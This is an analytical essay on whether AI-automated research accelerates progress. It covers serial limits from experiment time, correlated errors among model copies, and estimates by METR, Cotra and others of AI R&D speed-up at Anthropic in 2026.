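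Researchers can also get around the limit by starting the next test before the current one finishes. If each test has two possible outcomes, they can run follow-up tests for both, and for both outcomes of each test after that. But each additional step roughly doubles the number of tests, so covering ten steps at once takes 1,023. The method also works only if researchers can specify the later tests in advance.

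AI might instead find a route with fewer steps. Some of the inventions that Kolodny and colleagues call lucky leaps may make a long series of improvements unnecessary. A shorter route saves more time than shorter tests, because it also removes some of the searching. With 100 workers, halving the number of steps cuts the time from 60 years to 30, while halving the length of each test cuts it to 35. Nobody can tell in advance whether a shorter route exists, and none of the models estimates how often one does.

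### Copies and independent searchers

*N* in the formula is the number of workers who search independently. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model but they all search in the same places, *N* is far less than a thousand.

Suppose that the model never produces the right approach for 30% of the steps in a field, and that each attempt at the other steps has a 10% chance of success. One copy then finds a given step 7% of the time, and at least one of ten copies finds it 46% of the time. Ten independent searchers, each with a 7% chance of finding any given step, do slightly better, at 52%. The gap widens with larger numbers because no number of copies can find more than 70% of the steps, a level that about 17 independent searchers would reach.

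Language models tend to resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Copies of a single model probably have even more in common.

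Similar errors are a particular problem for checking. If a reviewer misses a certain mistake 10% of the time, three independent reviewers will all miss it only once in a thousand, but three copies that miss it for the same reason are no better than one. Shared files can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues' robot programmers inherited a faulty test, and every later session relied on it.

A group of copies can still do better than a single searcher. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues on data competitions, many agents that started from scratch did better than one agent with the same allowance of attempts. The agents used the same kind of model, so starting separately evidently led some of them to different solutions. Giving them different instructions, tools or training data should make their solutions more varied. The experiment does not show how much better a thousand agents would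 do than ten.

Programs can also merge what they learn more completely than people can. During training, many copies of a model typically work on different data and average the resulting changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the data, but the copies are then identical again. Derex and colleagues found the same conflict in their model of partly separate groups, where copying the best items used up the variety needed for the next combination. The smallest groups were held back mainly because they kept losing complex items, which exact copying would prevent. A company with a thousand copies might therefore do best to let them work separately for long periods and merge their results only occasionally, at least for problems that require combining different lines of work.

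### What writers expect from automated research

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate the advantages AI systems will have as a group. Human experts take years to train because nobody can copy a brain, but an AI company could copy its best worker, with everything that worker knows, as often as it could afford to. Copies could also merge what they had learned. Patel expects an enormous population and perfect transfer of knowledge, together, to speed up innovation greatly.

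The models support him on keeping and spreading knowledge, but less so on finding it. In Henrich's model, each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds the same fixed amount, and adds nothing if their results do not vary. In the model by Nunn and colleagues, where copying is exact but takes a researcher's time, progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. That limit would weaken if every copy received new knowledge automatically.

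O'Shei expects experiments and computing power to limit research. On this view, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for machines and for checking. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, examined what an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic merges implies about its researchers' output. If other work is a strict bottleneck and previously took half of researchers' time, they can at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if that work took no more than an eighth of their time. Alternatively, researchers may now write code they would previously have skipped, for instance to try less promising ideas, in which case eight times the code is much less than eight times the progress.

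### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic has more public evidence on this question than any other company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this has sped up progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between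 March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation.

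METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that no serial limit is binding yet, but outsiders cannot check it properly. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public report. Anthropic said that publishing the analysis could help other developers move faster, so they may have to rediscover knowledge that Anthropic's own staff and models can copy exactly.

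### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

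Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays the same. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

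Cotra compares each researcher now to one who gets ten days of work out of each calendar day. That is more than having the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring, however many people it added. The difference matters for the serial limit because additional copies help with parts of the search that workers can divide, while faster thinking also shortens the parts that one mind has to do in order. Neither additional copies nor faster thinking shortens an experiment that is already running.

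The gain in labour is the weakest number in this argument. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. That figure covers only part of research work and predates Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. Even so, a rise from 1.6 to 12 within a year would be very large. People also often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

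### Whether experiments already limit the pace

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers another explanation for the doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains the models, but companies also use a great deal of compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

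labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If experiment compute also grows tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test therefore has a strong reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic did so and gives labour 55% of the credit and compute 45%. This lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%.

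This argument concerns what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't measure what it did. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, relays the main objection, which is that if each additional unit of compute costs more than the last, the company buys less of it and AI deserves more of the credit. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt held back by ideas and compute but no longer by code, which fits Tadepalli's account.

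Anthropic certainly has more compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But this total does not show how much went to experiments, and steady growth would not explain a change of pace. Settling the dispute would require figures on how the company divided its compute before and after the acceleration.

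Kaplan's December post helps to separate the compute used for final training runs from the compute used for experiments. He writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Another forum user notes in a discussion of the post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the largest models could have used more. The size of the final training run has evidently not been the main limit. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if researchers need many experiments to find the algorithms that reduce the compute needed for the final run.

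The serial formula and Cotra's square-root rule can both reproduce the acceleration so far, but they give very different forecasts. Suppose researchers now search 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff report, and improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast. If test time is fixed, tests must have taken about 35% of the time for each step before AI arrived, and faster search alone cannot raise the pace above 2.9 times the old one. If researchers actually search only four times as fast, tests took 20% of the time and the limit is five times the old pace. Under the square-root rule there is no limit, and another twelvefold gain in labour would multiply the pace by 3.5.

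Real research is probably somewhere between a fixed *T* and the square-root rule. Companies can run more experiments side by side, which a fixed *T* leaves out, but they cannot replace all experiments with thought, which the square-root rule allows in principle. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight favours something closer to the square-root rule for the next year. This could be because AI makes experiments less necessary or because Anthropic can keep buying compute. In the second case, progress would slow if the money or the chips ran out.

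Much also depends on whether software can keep improving without more compute. Algorithms that help only at large scale make this less likely, because researchers with a fixed amount of compute would get less from them. Davidson expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training scale changes little in that time, so their figures should include little progress that depends on growing scale. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this.

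AI research is also well suited to automation because its tests run on computers and many of its results are scores. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, driven by reasoning models, but cautions that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have sped up as much. In a field that depends on physical experiments, even a very large gain in search speed may save little time. A thousand copies can propose better drugs and analyse trial results within a day, but they can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.
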